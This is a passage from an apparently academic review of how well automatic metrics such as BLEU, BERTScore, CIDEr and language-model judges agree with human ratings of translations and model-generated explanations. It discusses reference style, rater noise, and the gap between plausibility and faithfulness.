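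The translations of *On Mixtures* were nearly all good, with an average of 95.2 and a standard deviation of 4.8. The recipes averaged 79.9 with a standard deviation of 26.2, mainly because all three models failed badly on two passages full of rare names for minerals and plants. Pearson's coefficients with the specialists' ratings were:

| Score | *On Mixtures* | Drug recipes | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
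| BLEU-4 | −0.08 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| METEOR | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| BERTScore | −0.10 | 0.85 | 0.75 |

BERTScore's correlation of 0.75 across both works would count as medium on Reiter's scale, but it came from the recipes. Among the good translations, BERTScore was no help in judging quality. With only 30 translations of each work, the ranking of the seven scores that Zainaldin and colleagues tested is uncertain, but none of them correlated significantly with quality on *On Mixtures*.

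Some loss of correlation is unavoidable here, because when ratings barely vary, small errors in either the score or the ratings can outweigh the remaining differences. The loss doesn't necessarily mean that BERTScore is worse at judging *On Mixtures* in any absolute sense, but the score is still little help in choosing between two good translations. BLEU was also very low for individual passages, including a recipe translation that scored 9.1 even though the specialists rated it 95.7 out of 100.

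This matters for explanations because current models rarely write gibberish. If a validation study includes older models that wrote explanations like "People cannot be flying and flying at the same time", the score could agree well with human judgment only because it detects nonsense. That agreement would not show that the score can rank the fluent explanations of newer models.

### Language models as judges

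Translation researchers now also ask general-purpose language models to rate translations. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, compared 48 automatic raters, including BLEU and other established scores as baselines. They reported accuracies rather than correlation coefficients. System-level accuracy measures how far a rater agrees with people about which of two systems is better, taking into account how certain each comparison is. Segment-level accuracy measures how often the rater agrees with people about two translations of the same passage, including ties. Segments were usually about a paragraph long, so this is a text-level test.

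These are averages over the 14 language pairs that had references:

| Rater | Uses a reference? | System level | Segment level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | No | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| TASER-Ref (OpenAI's o3) | Yes | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| YiSi-1 | Yes | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | Yes | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| BERTScore | Yes | 0.770 | 0.553 |
| BLEU | Yes | 0.770 | 0.543 |
| Sentinel-cand | No | 0.572 | 0.494 |

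Language models were best at ranking whole systems, but three baselines, including YiSi-1 and chrF, led on single segments. YiSi-1 works much like BERTScore and gives rare words more weight, and chrF counts shared runs of characters instead of words. The baselines' lead surprised Lavie and colleagues, since trained scores had done better in recent years. They pointed out that the texts were longer and harder than before and the languages more varied, but did not settle on an explanation.

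The baselines' lead was less impressive because Sentinel-cand, a control that receives only the translation and so cannot check its meaning against the source text or a reference, reached 0.494. That was slightly above GPT-4.1 and only 0.064 below the best rater in the test. Locating errors was harder still. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) reports that the best automatic raters at WMT25 scored 9–13% on a measure of overlap with the words that people had marked as wrong, while human annotators scored 47%.

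A year later, the segment-level result had reversed. *Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan team, 2026) reproduces results from WMT26 for eight translation directions. At segment level, Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 0.736, compared with 0.601 for chrF and 0.496 for BERTScore. At system level the gap was small, with Gemini at 0.924 and chrF at 0.890. A rater based on the older Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.510 at segment level, below chrF.

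The segment-level figures for WMT25 and WMT26 aren't directly comparable. WMT26 used a form of Pearson's coefficient instead of an accuracy, and its human annotators followed a different procedure. Professional translators wrote the WMT25 references from scratch, whereas WMT (2026) planned to make its references by correcting machine translations or by generating and selecting them automatically. References made by correction may favour overlap scores, because they differ from the machine translation mostly where an editor thought a change was worth making. *LocQE* (2026), which used human corrections of machine output as references, found much higher correlations for surface-level scores than earlier work had. Even if WMT26's references gave chrF this advantage, it still did poorly there.

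Gemini 3.6 Flash got its result by reading the source text and the translation, without any reference, so it could recognize a correct translation that was unlike any reference. A similar judge for explanations would read the question, the answer and the explanation.

Scores that depend on references are also less reliable when the references are weaker. Lavie and colleagues compared language pairs where human raters ranked the reference translation first with pairs where they ranked it in the middle. On the pairs with weaker references, system-level agreement with human judgment was lower by 0.163 for YiSi-1, 0.151 for BLEU and 0.148 for BERTScore, but by only 0.030 for GPT-4.1. Professionals wrote even the weaker references, so the problem may be worse with crowd-written ones like those in e-SNLI.

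A score can also become less reliable when systems are trained to do well on it. Some WMT25 contestants had tuned their systems to do well on automatic scores, particularly COMET, which is trained on human ratings. When Lavie and colleagues left out systems that might have been tuned, one version of COMET's system-level agreement with human judgment rose from 0.709 to 0.770. They advised against evaluating a system with any score used in its training. Kayser and colleagues used a combined similarity score to choose training settings, which is a mild case of the same problem and one reason their human ratings are more informative than their automatic scores.

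### What the raters were asked

Each of these studies compares a score with human judgments on a particular question. WMT's raters in 2019 judged how well a translation conveyed the meaning of a text. The Galen specialists counted errors in terminology and content and deliberately ignored style, so even BERTScore's 0.85 on the drug recipes is no evidence that it can detect elegant prose. The captioning experts judged whether a caption described a photograph accurately. A high correlation supports using the score only as a substitute for the judgment it was tested against, and only on similar texts.

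Ratings don't necessarily predict usefulness, the outcome that Reiter's medical comparison was about. Only one of the 34 papers in Reiter's review correlated system-level BLEU with how well people performed a task using the text, and all of its correlations were low or negative. None of the 34 measured effects on real users.

Human ratings are also noisy. Tencent's team had ten professional annotators score the same 651 translations from 0 to 100, and the standard deviation of the ten scores for a translation averaged 15.57 points. A low correlation can therefore come partly from noise in the ratings, especially when it is computed over individual texts with one rater each. Averaging over more raters reduces this noise, but the correlation still measures only agreement with human ratings.

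For explanations, the question usually concerns plausibility. Could a score that predicts plausibility serve as an indirect measure of faithfulness, on the grounds that the two often go together? Correlations don't chain that easily. Suppose a score has a Pearson correlation of a with plausibility, and plausibility has a correlation of b with faithfulness. The score's correlation with faithfulness can then be as low as

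ab − √[(1 − a²)(1 − b²)].

If a and b are both 0.70, the lower edge of Reiter's medium range, the minimum is 0.49 − 0.51 = −0.02, so the score might have no relationship to faithfulness. If both are 0.85, the minimum is about 0.44, which is still low on Reiter's scale. A study of human ratings cannot supply b. To estimate it, researchers would have to measure the faithfulness of the same explanations by some other means.

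## Agreement with human ratings of explanations

Camburu and colleagues distrusted BLEU because it scored their first model's explanations about as highly as human ones (both about 22.5), although they judged only about 35% of the model's explanations correct, even with partial credit for incomplete ones. In a similar check, about 90% of the human explanations were correct. A reviewer of their paper agreed that the scores "are not very meaningful" and worried that nobody could compare future models without grading explanations by hand (NeurIPS, 2018).

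The paper also has some evidence for BLEU. Two other models, which wrote the explanation first and then chose a label from it, scored 24.14 and 27.58. Of their explanations, 49.8% and 64.27% were correct, so BLEU ranked the three models in the right order. However, it ranked the two better models above the human writers, who were right far more often. Spearman's coefficient is 1 for the three models alone and 0.4 with the human writers as a fourth "system". Three or four systems are too few to prove much, but BLEU may be more useful for comparing models like these, which had similar designs and learned from the same explanations, than for comparing them with a different kind of writer.

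### Correlations over single explanations

Two studies from 2021 computed text-level correlations. In *A Study of Automatic Metrics for the Evaluation of Natural Language Explanations*, Clinciu, Eshghi and Hastie (2021) asked 85 people to explain three Bayesian networks, which are diagrams with arrows showing which variables influence others. In one network, a burglary or an earthquake can set off an alarm. A second group, with 56 people in the final sample, rated the explanations from 1 to 7 for informativeness ("How relevant the information of an explanation is") and clarity ("How clear the meaning of an explanation is"). Clinciu and colleagues named the collection ExBAN.

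The other study, *e-ViL*, covered four models and three datasets. For each pairing of model and dataset, three raters judged each of 300 explanations of answers that the model had got right. The raters first answered the question themselves, and Kayser and colleagues ignored ratings from anyone who got it wrong. This left 3,566 explanations, the largest sample of its kind at the time.

The Spearman correlations with human ratings were:

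| Score | ExBAN, informativeness | ExBAN, clarity | VQA-X | e-SNLI-VE | VCR | All three *e-ViL* datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.373 | 0.139 | 0.038 | 0.216 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.399 | 0.131 | 0.050 | 0.238 |
| METEOR | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.438 | 0.186 | 0.113 | 0.288 |
| CIDEr | – | – | 0.404 | 0.133 | 0.093 | 0.245 |
| BERTScore | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.431 | 0.189 | 0.138 | 0.293 |
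| BLEURT | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.338 | 0.208 | 0.128 | 0.248 |

All of these correlations are low on Reiter's scale, where anything under 0.70 counts as low. If scores and ratings both followed a normal distribution, a correlation of 0.293 would mean that people prefer the higher-scoring of two random explanations about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For CIDEr's correlation of 0.093 on VCR, the figure would be about 53%.

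The score that agrees best with human ratings also varies by dataset. BLEURT did best on ExBAN and e-SNLI-VE but worst on VQA-X, while METEOR did best on VQA-X and worst on ExBAN's informativeness ratings. Doing well on one explanation task therefore doesn't make a score a safe choice for another.

ExBAN should have been a fairly easy test. Clinciu and colleagues counted ratings of 5 or more as good and lower ones as bad, then removed every explanation whose numbers of good and bad ratings differed by one or less. An explanation with three ratings was kept only if all three raters agreed. This left 142 of the 250 explanations. The references were explanations that raters had given top marks for both qualities, so the scores measured similarity to texts the raters were known to like. People wrote all the explanations, so quality ranged from clear sentences to "Sensors = Alarm = prevention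 or ALERT."

Some scores were still odd. "The alarm is triggered by a burglary or an earthquake" got top marks from the raters but a BLEU-4 of 0. For another network, "The harvest and subsidy contribute to the cost, cost then buys??" had a BERTScore of 0.20, the same as a top-rated explanation of that network.

A more basic difference between ExBAN and self-explanation is that ExBAN's raters could see the whole Bayesian network, so they could check an explanation against it. Nobody can check an explanation of a large neural network by looking at the network.

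In *e-ViL*, the correlations differ a lot between datasets. For every score in the table, the correlation for all three datasets combined is higher than the average of the three separate correlations (0.293 compared with 0.253 for BERTScore). This is probably because VQA-X explanations tended to get both higher scores and higher ratings than the others, so the combined correlation partly reflects differences between datasets. The separate correlations are more relevant because researchers usually compare models on one dataset at a time.

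Kayser and colleagues attribute the low correlations on VCR to its more complex and speculative explanations, which leave more ways to explain the same thing. In one VCR example, the question is what would happen if one person gave another a bottle of wine. The reference explanation is that the second person would get drunk because he is sad and sad people tend to drink too much. A different guess about the man's character could be just as reasonable but share few words with the reference. VQA-X explanations are much more predictable. If the answer is "surfing", most people will mention a surfboard or a wave, and someone could write the explanation without looking at the picture.

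Poor references are a less likely cause. Raters answered "yes" or "weak yes" in 87.9% of their judgments of VCR references, compared with 82.8% for e-SNLI-VE, yet nearly all the scores did worse on VCR.

### Ranking whole models

Weak text-level correlations would matter less if average scores still put models in the right order. The appendix to *e-ViL* gives average scores for the four models, which can be set beside their average human ratings:

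| Dataset | Order by human rating (0–100) | Order by CIDEr | Order by BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-X | e-UG 71.5, RVT 67.1, PJ-X 65.4, FME 63.2 | FME, PJ-X, e-UG, RVT | e-UG, RVT, FME, PJ-X |
| e-SNLI-VE | e-UG 68.9, PJ-X 59.6, RVT 59.4, FME 58.5 | e-UG, FME, RVT, PJ-X | e-UG, RVT, FME, PJ-X |
| VCR | e-UG 65.1, RVT 61.8, FME 58.5, PJ-X 52.7 | e-UG, RVT, FME, PJ-X | FME, e-UG, RVT, PJ-X |

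On VQA-X, CIDEr ranked the raters' least favourite model first and their second favourite last. Its system-level Spearman correlation was −0.8, although its text-level correlation was 0.404. On VCR, it ranked all four models in the same order as the raters did, although its text-level correlation was only 0.093. So a metric can correlate somewhat with ratings of single explanations and still rank the models wrongly, or the reverse.

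Four models are too few to say how often this happens. A random ordering would have a one in three chance of giving a coefficient of at least 0.8 or at most −0.8, and on e-SNLI-VE the raters scored the bottom three models almost equally. The most reliable finding is about e-UG, which people rated highest on every dataset but which CIDEr ranked third on VQA-X, and BERTScore and BLEU-4 ranked second on VCR. The combined score that Kayser and colleagues used to choose training settings was also higher for FME than for e-UG on VCR, at 34.8 to 27.6.

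In *Does External Knowledge Help Explainable Natural Language Inference?*, Schuff, Yang and colleagues (2021) tested whether adding outside knowledge to e-SNLI models in various ways improved their explanations. Because Clinciu and colleagues had found that BLEURT agreed with people better than BLEU did, they also checked whether BLEURT could replace a user study. Crowd workers rated explanations from seven models, along with the human references, for 100 sentence pairs. Each system received 500 ratings on each of four questions, which concerned the label, the explanation, its grammar and its use of common sense.

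The models differed by up to 10.17 points in BLEU and 0.31 in BLEURT, but the pairs of models with these largest gaps did not differ significantly in human ratings on any of the four questions. Mathur and colleagues' results showed that people usually notice much smaller differences in BLEU in translation.

Two differences between the models' explanation ratings were significant, and in both cases the higher-rated model also scored more than 7 points higher on BLEU. The other differences weren't significant, but that doesn't prove the models were equally good, especially since Schuff and colleagues discarded 31% of the responses because workers had answered suspiciously fast.

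In their study, the human references ranked in the lower half of the eight systems on all four questions and did not differ significantly from any model. If people rate the references no higher than the models' explanations, we have little reason to expect that making a model's explanations more like the references will raise its ratings.

In *Explanation Regeneration via Information Bottleneck* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2022), three crowd workers rated several qualities of each explanation separately, from 1 to 3. Sufficiency, for example, meant that an explanation gave the reason the answer fits the question. On ECQA, a dataset of commonsense questions, Li and colleagues found that ratings for grammar were consistent with BLEU and BERTScore, while ratings for sufficiency and conciseness clearly were not. They published a chart rather than coefficients, so it is uncertain how strong this pattern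 is. Grammar may also have been an easy test, since most of the systems got nearly full marks for it.

Their averages for whole systems give a somewhat different picture:

| System (ECQA) | Grammar | Sufficiency | Conciseness | BLEU-4 | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 trained on ECQA's explanations | 2.94 | 2.40 | 1.84 | 11.22 | 87.67 |
| Prompted model, filtered and rewritten | 2.93 | 2.35 | 2.56 | 3.19 | 85.86 |
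| Prompted model, filtered | 2.90 | 2.30 | 1.77 | 3.39 | 85.35 |
| Prompted model, rewritten | 2.97 | 2.17 | 2.59 | 2.78 | 85.02 |
| Prompted model | 2.88 | 2.02 | 1.73 | 3.15 | 84.38 |
| BottleSum | 1.95 | 1.57 | 1.75 | 3.78 | 84.75 |

BottleSum extracts fragments from a longer draft. One of its outputs, for an e-SNLI item, was "People. The inference is that the city is full of people. The." BottleSum had the worst grammar and sufficiency of the six systems but the second-highest BLEU-4. BERTScore's system-level Spearman correlation with sufficiency was 0.94 on ECQA, where it swapped only the last two systems, and 0.77 on e-SNLI, compared with 0.31 and 0.14 for BLEU-4. So BERTScore can sometimes rank a mixed group of systems by how well their explanations justify an answer, even though it is unreliable for single explanations.

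A system can have a large lead in BLEU-4 without a similarly large lead in human ratings. The trained GPT-2 model's BLEU-4 was almost three times that of any other system, but its sufficiency rating was only 0.05 above the runner-up's, and two systems were far more concise.

In another comparison, all the scores agreed with human raters. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Unsupervised Explanation Generation via Correct Instantiations*, asked a language model to explain why statements such as "John put an elephant into the fridge" make no sense. They tested a prompting method that first generates similar statements that do make sense. The method raised BLEU from 1.88 to 3.39 and BERTScore from 48.68 to 51.50, and raters preferred its explanations to those from plain prompting by 37% to 20%, with the rest tied. The result on e-SNLI was similar. Cheng and colleagues nevertheless considered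 BLEU "too harsh" for explanations, and with only two systems to compare, a score unrelated to explanation quality would favor the one raters preferred half the time.

### Newer models

These studies all used models from 2022 or earlier. Few researchers have since correlated reference-based scores with human ratings of self-explanations, so the evidence on current models comes mostly from related tasks.

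*EuroExec* (2026) tested models on business decisions and had experts grade the answers. On 32 questions with expert-written references, the Pearson correlation with the grades was 0.27 for BLEU and 0.37 for ROUGE. These correlations are about as low as those for the older models. Claude Opus 4.8 had a higher BLEU score than Claude Fable 5 (4.1 to 3.7), although the experts preferred Fable 5 (4.15 to 3.68). GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the same BLEU score. Mistral Large had the lowest, and the experts also rated it well below these four.

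Other recent results are also mostly negative. On statistics problems, *Can LLM Reasoning Be Trusted?* (2026) reports that BLEU and BERTScore agreed with human scores far less than any language-model judge did, though BERTScore did correlate with human ratings of correctness for some models. *From Issues to Insights* (2026), which generated explanations from software documents, abandoned BLEU, ROUGE, METEOR and BERTScore because these metrics penalized valid paraphrases and missed errors such as a file limit of "500MB" instead of "50MB".

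German law is an exception. In *BenGER* (2026), ROUGE correlated at 0.68 with human reviewers' grades for 45 legal solutions, 15 of which were written by language models. A legal solution applies each condition of a rule to the facts in turn, so two good solutions to the same case probably share a lot of wording. This is consistent with *e-ViL*, where the scores agreed most with human ratings on the dataset with the most predictable explanations.

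Using a language-model judge instead of reference-based scores doesn't guarantee good agreement either. For explanations of fact-checking verdicts, *FinGrAct* (2025) found Pearson correlations of 0.147 to 0.520 with human scores, depending on the judging method. *Self-Rationalization in the Wild* (2025) tested several automatic raters that need no reference, and a model trained to predict whether an explanation is acceptable matched human ratings best. But the reference-free raters tended to score models trained on only a few examples higher, while people slightly preferred models trained on full datasets.

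Sun cites work that treats similarity to human explanations as an indication of how plausible users would find an explanation. The text-level correlations suggest that, for a single explanation, similarity gives only a weak indication of plausibility, and on some datasets almost no indication.

### How much rater disagreement can explain

A standard formula estimates how much noise in the ratings lowers a correlation. If the raters' errors are random and unrelated to the score, then for Pearson's coefficient:

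- observed correlation = true correlation × √R
- R = kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

Here r is the reliability of one rater, the share of variation in their marks that reflects real differences between explanations, and R is the reliability of the average of k raters. If r is 0.4 and three people rate each explanation, R is 1.2 ÷ 1.8 ≈ 0.67. Even a score that tracked the real differences perfectly would then have a correlation of only √0.67 ≈ 0.82 with the average rating.

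*e-ViL* doesn't report how well its raters agreed, but the other studies give some idea. They use Krippendorff's alpha or Fleiss' kappa, which are both 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and can serve as rough estimates of r. In ExBAN, alpha was 0.377 for informativeness and 0.319 for clarity, even after Clinciu and colleagues removed the contested explanations. In Li and colleagues' study, alpha ranged from 0.36 to 0.67, depending on the system. In Cheng and colleagues' study, kappa was 0.47 and 0.39 for the two sets of preferences.

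Rater noise on this scale can't explain most of the gap. With r at 0.4, correcting BERTScore's 0.293 for noise raises it only to about 0.36. (This treats Spearman's coefficient like Pearson's, which is close enough here.) For noise to reduce a true correlation of 0.70 to 0.293, r would have to be about 0.07, meaning the raters agreed barely more than chance.

Noise in human ratings may be a bigger problem for future studies. In Li and colleagues' results, raters agreed least about the human-written explanations (about 0.36 on both datasets), which they also rated highest for sufficiency. When nearly every explanation is good, raters disagree over small differences. Studies of strong models will therefore need more raters per explanation to detect the same true correlation.

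Averaging over more raters doesn't remove preferences that they share. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026), the number of words in an explanation had a Spearman correlation of 0.458 with human ratings, which is higher than any score in *e-ViL*. The tasks are different, and longer explanations may have been more informative. But the comparison suggests that a study reporting a correlation for BERTScore should also report one for word count, in case this much simpler measure does as well.

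### What the raters were asked

Raters in *e-ViL* answered the question "Given the image and the question/hypothesis, does the explanation justify the ..." This question is about plausibility, or how good an argument the explanation makes for the answer. The instructions also advised raters to think of their own explanation before reading the ones on the screen, and to use it as an anchor for their judgments. To some extent, then, they were comparing the model's explanation with a human one, which should have made the reference-based scores agree better with their ratings.

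For the measure that Schuff and colleagues call "explanation correctness", workers saw the statement "The predicted explanation supports the model's answer prediction". This again concerns the argument, although the measure's name sounds closer to faithfulness. Workers could also be lenient. One accepted "playing a piano requires one to be on the hands" as support for the claim that a pianist's hands are on the keys, while marking its grammar as wrong. Li and colleagues' sufficiency ratings and Cheng and colleagues' preferences also concern how well the text explains the answer. None of these studies gave raters any information about how the model had reached its answer.

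Two models in *e-ViL* show why that matters. FME was designed to make the explanation depend on the same visual features as the answer, though the simplified version that Kayser and colleagues used may not have done so. Raters put it last on two of the three datasets, but the question they answered gave them no way to reward any such dependence. RVT's only information about the image was a list of detected objects, yet raters put it second on VQA-X and VCR. Kayser and colleagues also trained a version of RVT with no information about the image. It got almost the same automatic scores as RVT, and its CIDEr on VCR was slightly higher (30.6 compared with 30.1). They concluded that RVT had learned to write convincing explanations with little use of the image.

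Asking raters about the model's reasoning wouldn't solve the problem, because people can be sure they understand a model and be mistaken. *Faithful and Plausible Natural Language Explanations for Image Classification* (2024) asked people whether an explanation helped them understand the decision process, but notes in a footnote that their answers measure subjective opinion, not faithfulness. Kayser and colleagues left faithfulness to future work, as did *ProBel* (2026), which uses BERTScore to grade explanations of why a text is propaganda.

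## Plausibility or imitation of style

A model trained on tens of thousands of human explanations learns which reasons people give, as well as how long their sentences are, how they begin and which words they favour. All of this makes its explanations more similar to the references, but only learning the reasons has much to do with whether the model's own reasons are good. The objection to reference-based scores is that a high score may reflect only how well a model has learned the length, phrasing and habits of the people who wrote the references.

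Style here means anything a writer could change in an explanation without changing the reason it gives. The strong form of the objection is that similarity scores measure only style. A weaker form is that style affects the scores enough to change which of two models scores higher. Even the weaker form, if true, would make the scores unreliable for comparing a model trained on a dataset's explanations with a general-purpose model that was not.

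### Three causes of a low score

An explanation can score low because it gives the reference's reason in other words, because it gives a different reason that is just as good, or because its reason is bad. Kayser and colleagues illustrate the problem of different reasons in *e-ViL*. If the question is "Is the girl happy?" and the answer is yes, one person might write "Because she has a big smile on her face" and another "Because her team just scored a goal". Here are the scores when the first sentence is the reference, with two invented explanations added:

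| Explanation | What differs from the reference | BLEU-1 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Because she is grinning from ear to ear" | The wording | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| "Because her team just scored a goal" | The reason | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| "Because she has a big frown on her face" | The reason, which is now bad | 0.89 | 0.89 |

The bad explanation has a much higher ROUGE-L score than both good ones, whose scores are almost the same. BERTScore should do better with "grinning", which is close in meaning to "smile". But it probably also gives "frown" a high similarity to "smile", since the two words occur in similar sentences. And without the photograph, no metric can check whether the girl's team has scored.

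What a score can tell apart therefore depends on its inputs:

| Score | Can it recognize the same reason in other words? | Can it tell a second valid reason from a bad one? |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU, ROUGE-L, CIDEr | No | No |
| METEOR, SPICE | If a synonym list covers the words | No |
| BERTScore, BLEURT | Partly | No |
| Judge model with only the reference | Yes, in principle | Only by general knowledge |
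| Judge model with the reference, image and question | Yes, in principle | Yes, in principle |

### When the references change style

The clearest evidence that reference style matters comes from translation. Human translators tend to keep the sentence structure of the original, which gives their work a recognizable style called translationese. In *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*, Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020) had linguists rewrite German reference translations as much as possible without changing the meaning. For example, the linguists changed a sentence saying that the bells of St. Martin's were falling silent because churches in Harlem had problems into one saying that the problems of Harlem's churches were silencing the bells.

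With the paraphrases as references, the scores agreed better with human judgments of whole systems. On the 2018 WMT data, Kendall's coefficient rose from 0.75 to 0.91 for BLEU and from 0.80 to 0.90 for BERTScore. The gains on the 2019 data were smaller, from 0.72 to 0.79 for BLEU and from 0.78 to 0.82 for BERTScore. BERTScore is less sensitive to paraphrasing than BLEU, but style still affects it.

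Freitag and colleagues also compared three of their own systems. The first was trained only on sentences paired with their translations. The other two also used ordinary German text, which made their output more natural. One of these used the text to train a second model that rewrote the translations. The other used back-translation, which creates extra training pairs by machine-translating German text into English.

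| | Paired sentences only | Second model rewrites | Back-translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rating (0–100) | 84.5 | 86.1 | 87.8 |
| BLEU, original references | 39.4 | 34.6 | 37.9 |
| BLEU, paraphrased references | 12.5 | 12.7 | 12.9 |

Scoring against the original references ranked the worst system first. Scoring against the paraphrases gave the right order, though the margins were so small that chance may have helped. The matching word sequences suggest why the original references were misleading. For the top system of 2019, the four-token sequence that most often matched the original references was the German for ", he said.", with 28 matches. One of the most frequent matches with the paraphrases was "Wheeling, West Virginia", with three. Raters had judged the original references slightly more accurate than the paraphrases (85.3 to 81.8), even though they were worse for scoring.

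This confirms the weaker form of the charge for translation. When the style of the references changed but their meaning stayed roughly the same, the ranking of the systems changed too. A model trained on a dataset's explanations is similar to the translation system that learned only from paired sentences.

References can also favour text that copies the input. In text simplification, a system rewrites a sentence to make it easier to read, often by splitting it in two. In *BLEU is Not Suitable for the Evaluation of Text Simplification*, Sulem, Abend and Rappoport (2018) compared sentences that people had split by hand with the unchanged originals. Against eight references, the originals got a BLEU score of 94.63, although they had not been simplified, and the split sentences got 73.03. The reference writers had mostly replaced difficult words and had not split sentences. Across seven systems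 that did no splitting, BLEU's correlation with human ratings of simplicity was −0.59. When the split sentences were used as references instead, the correlation across six other systems was still −0.70.

The same problem can arise with e-SNLI explanations, because the workers who wrote them had to reuse words from the input. For example, one reference is "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed". Copying the premise, "An adult dressed in black holds a stick", gets a BLEU-1 of 0.26 without explaining anything. That is higher than the 0.17 for "Someone carrying something does not have free hands", an invented explanation that does give the reason.

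Length can matter even more than wording. In their review of captioning scores, Sarto and colleagues asked general-purpose models for both a brief description of each photograph and an unrestricted one:

| Captions | Average words | CIDEr | CLIPScore (no reference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2, trained on COCO captions | 9.6 | 146.0 | 0.782 |
| Human | 10.4 | 87.6 | 0.782 |
| InstructBLIP, brief | 10.2 | 142.2 | 0.786 |
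| InstructBLIP, unrestricted | 43.3 | 2.8 | 0.828 |
| LLaVA-1.5, brief | 14.5 | 69.6 | 0.785 |
| LLaVA-1.5, unrestricted | 49.5 | 0.3 | 0.813 |

A different prompt lowered LLaVA-1.5's CIDEr score from 69.6 to almost zero. The length penalty in CIDEr-D, the usual variant, could cause this drop alone, since it cuts a 50-word caption's score against a 10-word reference to less than a billionth. Longer captions also contain different information, and possibly more mistakes, so the drop isn't purely an effect of style. But CLIPScore, which compares the caption with the photograph, went up.

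The human captions scored far below BLIP-2's, and even below those of a captioning model from 2015 (97.2). This can happen because CIDEr is meant to measure agreement with the majority, and a trained model learns to write what most people would write, while each person has quirks. A model can therefore beat people on CIDEr without writing better captions.

### Style without content

If the strong form of the charge were true and the scores measured only style, an explanation in the right style would score well even if it belonged to a different question. *CLEVR-X* (2022), which introduced a dataset of computer-generated explanations, includes a baseline that tests this by picking an explanation at random from the training set for each test question. The paper compares the baseline with two trained models, PJ-X and a version of FME, whose scores cover only the questions they answered correctly.

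| Score | VQA-X, random | VQA-X, trained | e-SNLI-VE, random | e-SNLI-VE, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 0.9 | 22.7–23.1 | 0.4 | 7.3–8.2 |
| METEOR | 6.5 | 19.7–20.4 | 5.4 | 14.7–15.6 |
| ROUGE-L | 18.4 | 46.0–47.1 | 9.9 | 28.6–29.9 |
| CIDEr | 21.6 | 82.7–87.0 | 2.6 | 72.5–83.6 |

Similarity scores reflect more than imitation of style. On e-SNLI-VE, explanations with the right style but the wrong content got about 3% of the best trained model's CIDEr score and a third of its ROUGE-L score. ROUGE-L gives common words full credit, so the choice of score matters a great deal here. These results don't show how a good reason in an unfamiliar style would score, and that is the kind of explanation a general-purpose model gives.

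Content that only sounds relevant is harder to catch. In *Probing Vision-Language Understanding through the Visual Entailment Task*, Pitta, Kouwenhoven and Verhoef (2025) replaced the photographs in e-SNLI-VE with black images and asked Llama 3.2 Vision to explain its labels. For the hypothesis "2 basketball players", the model wrote that the image "shows two individuals wearing basketball jerseys". Its explanations for the black images had a BERTScore of 0.871, compared with 0.866 to 0.869 for the real photographs.

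This comparison is weaker than it appears, because the model made little use of the photographs even when it had them. Its accuracy was 41–45% with them and 36–37% without. The results after fine-tuning (further training on the dataset itself) are more informative. Accuracy rose to 83.3%, but BERTScore rose only to 0.892. With the same prompt, precision rose by 0.04 and recall by 0.01. So the fine-tuned explanations covered the references only slightly better, but contained fewer words without a close match there. One would expect this if the model had mainly learned to leave out phrases like "The image shows", though it may also have stopped inventing details.

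### Fine-tuned and prompted explainers

A prompted model gets instructions and perhaps a few examples, but no further training. If its explanations score much lower than a fine-tuned model's on similarity to human-written references, but people like them just as much, the gap in scores probably comes from something other than plausibility.

Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues (2021), in *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations*, compared GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, with the crowd workers whose explanations serve as references. They gave GPT-3 the correct answer and 8 to 24 examples of explanations. Raters then saw one explanation from GPT-3 and one from the dataset for each of 250 items. In one version of the test, the examples came from the dataset. In another, the researchers wrote better ones. In a third, they also added a filter, trained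 on raters' judgments, that chose the best of five GPT-3 explanations. These are the percentages of preferences for GPT-3 and for the crowd workers, with the rest tied:

| Dataset | Crowd-written examples | Researchers' examples | Researchers' examples and filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoS-E | 44.8 to 20.3 | 78.9 to 7.2 | 93.5 to 2.9 |
| ECQA | 34.4 to 52.7 | 45.7 to 44.5 | 70.1 to 19.9 |
| e-SNLI | 24.8 to 63.6 | 40.7 to 49.6 | 43.2 to 49.9 |

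BLEU and BERTScore give full marks to a reference compared with itself, so they would have ranked the crowd worker's explanation first in practically every pair. But with the filter, raters preferred the other explanation in 93.5% of pairs on CoS-E and 43.2% on e-SNLI. The problem is worst where the references are poor. Given crowd-written examples, GPT-3 reproduced CoS-E's "rivers flow trough valleys", including the misspelling. Copying that sentence would raise GPT-3's score on the many items that have it as their reference.

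Raters respond to style too. In the same study, their judgments of whether an explanation was acceptable correlated more with grammar (0.31) than with support for the answer (0.22) or new information (0.05). Wiegreffe and colleagues also trained a version of the filter that read only the explanation. On e-SNLI items, a random choice among the five explanations was acceptable to all three raters 14.7% of the time, compared with 30.9% for the explanation-only filter's choice and 38.7% for the full filter's. About two thirds of the improvement was therefore possible without seeing the question or answer. A score could agree with raters partly because both depend on how well the explanation is written.

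A direct test would compare fine-tuned and prompted models on both CIDEr and human ratings, using the same VQA-X or e-SNLI items. No such comparison seems to exist. The nearest is the ECQA study by Li and colleagues, in which the fine-tuned GPT-2 had a large lead over the best prompted system in BLEU-4 but almost none in sufficiency. This fits well with the charge that similarity to references rewards imitation of style, although it comes from one dataset and old models.

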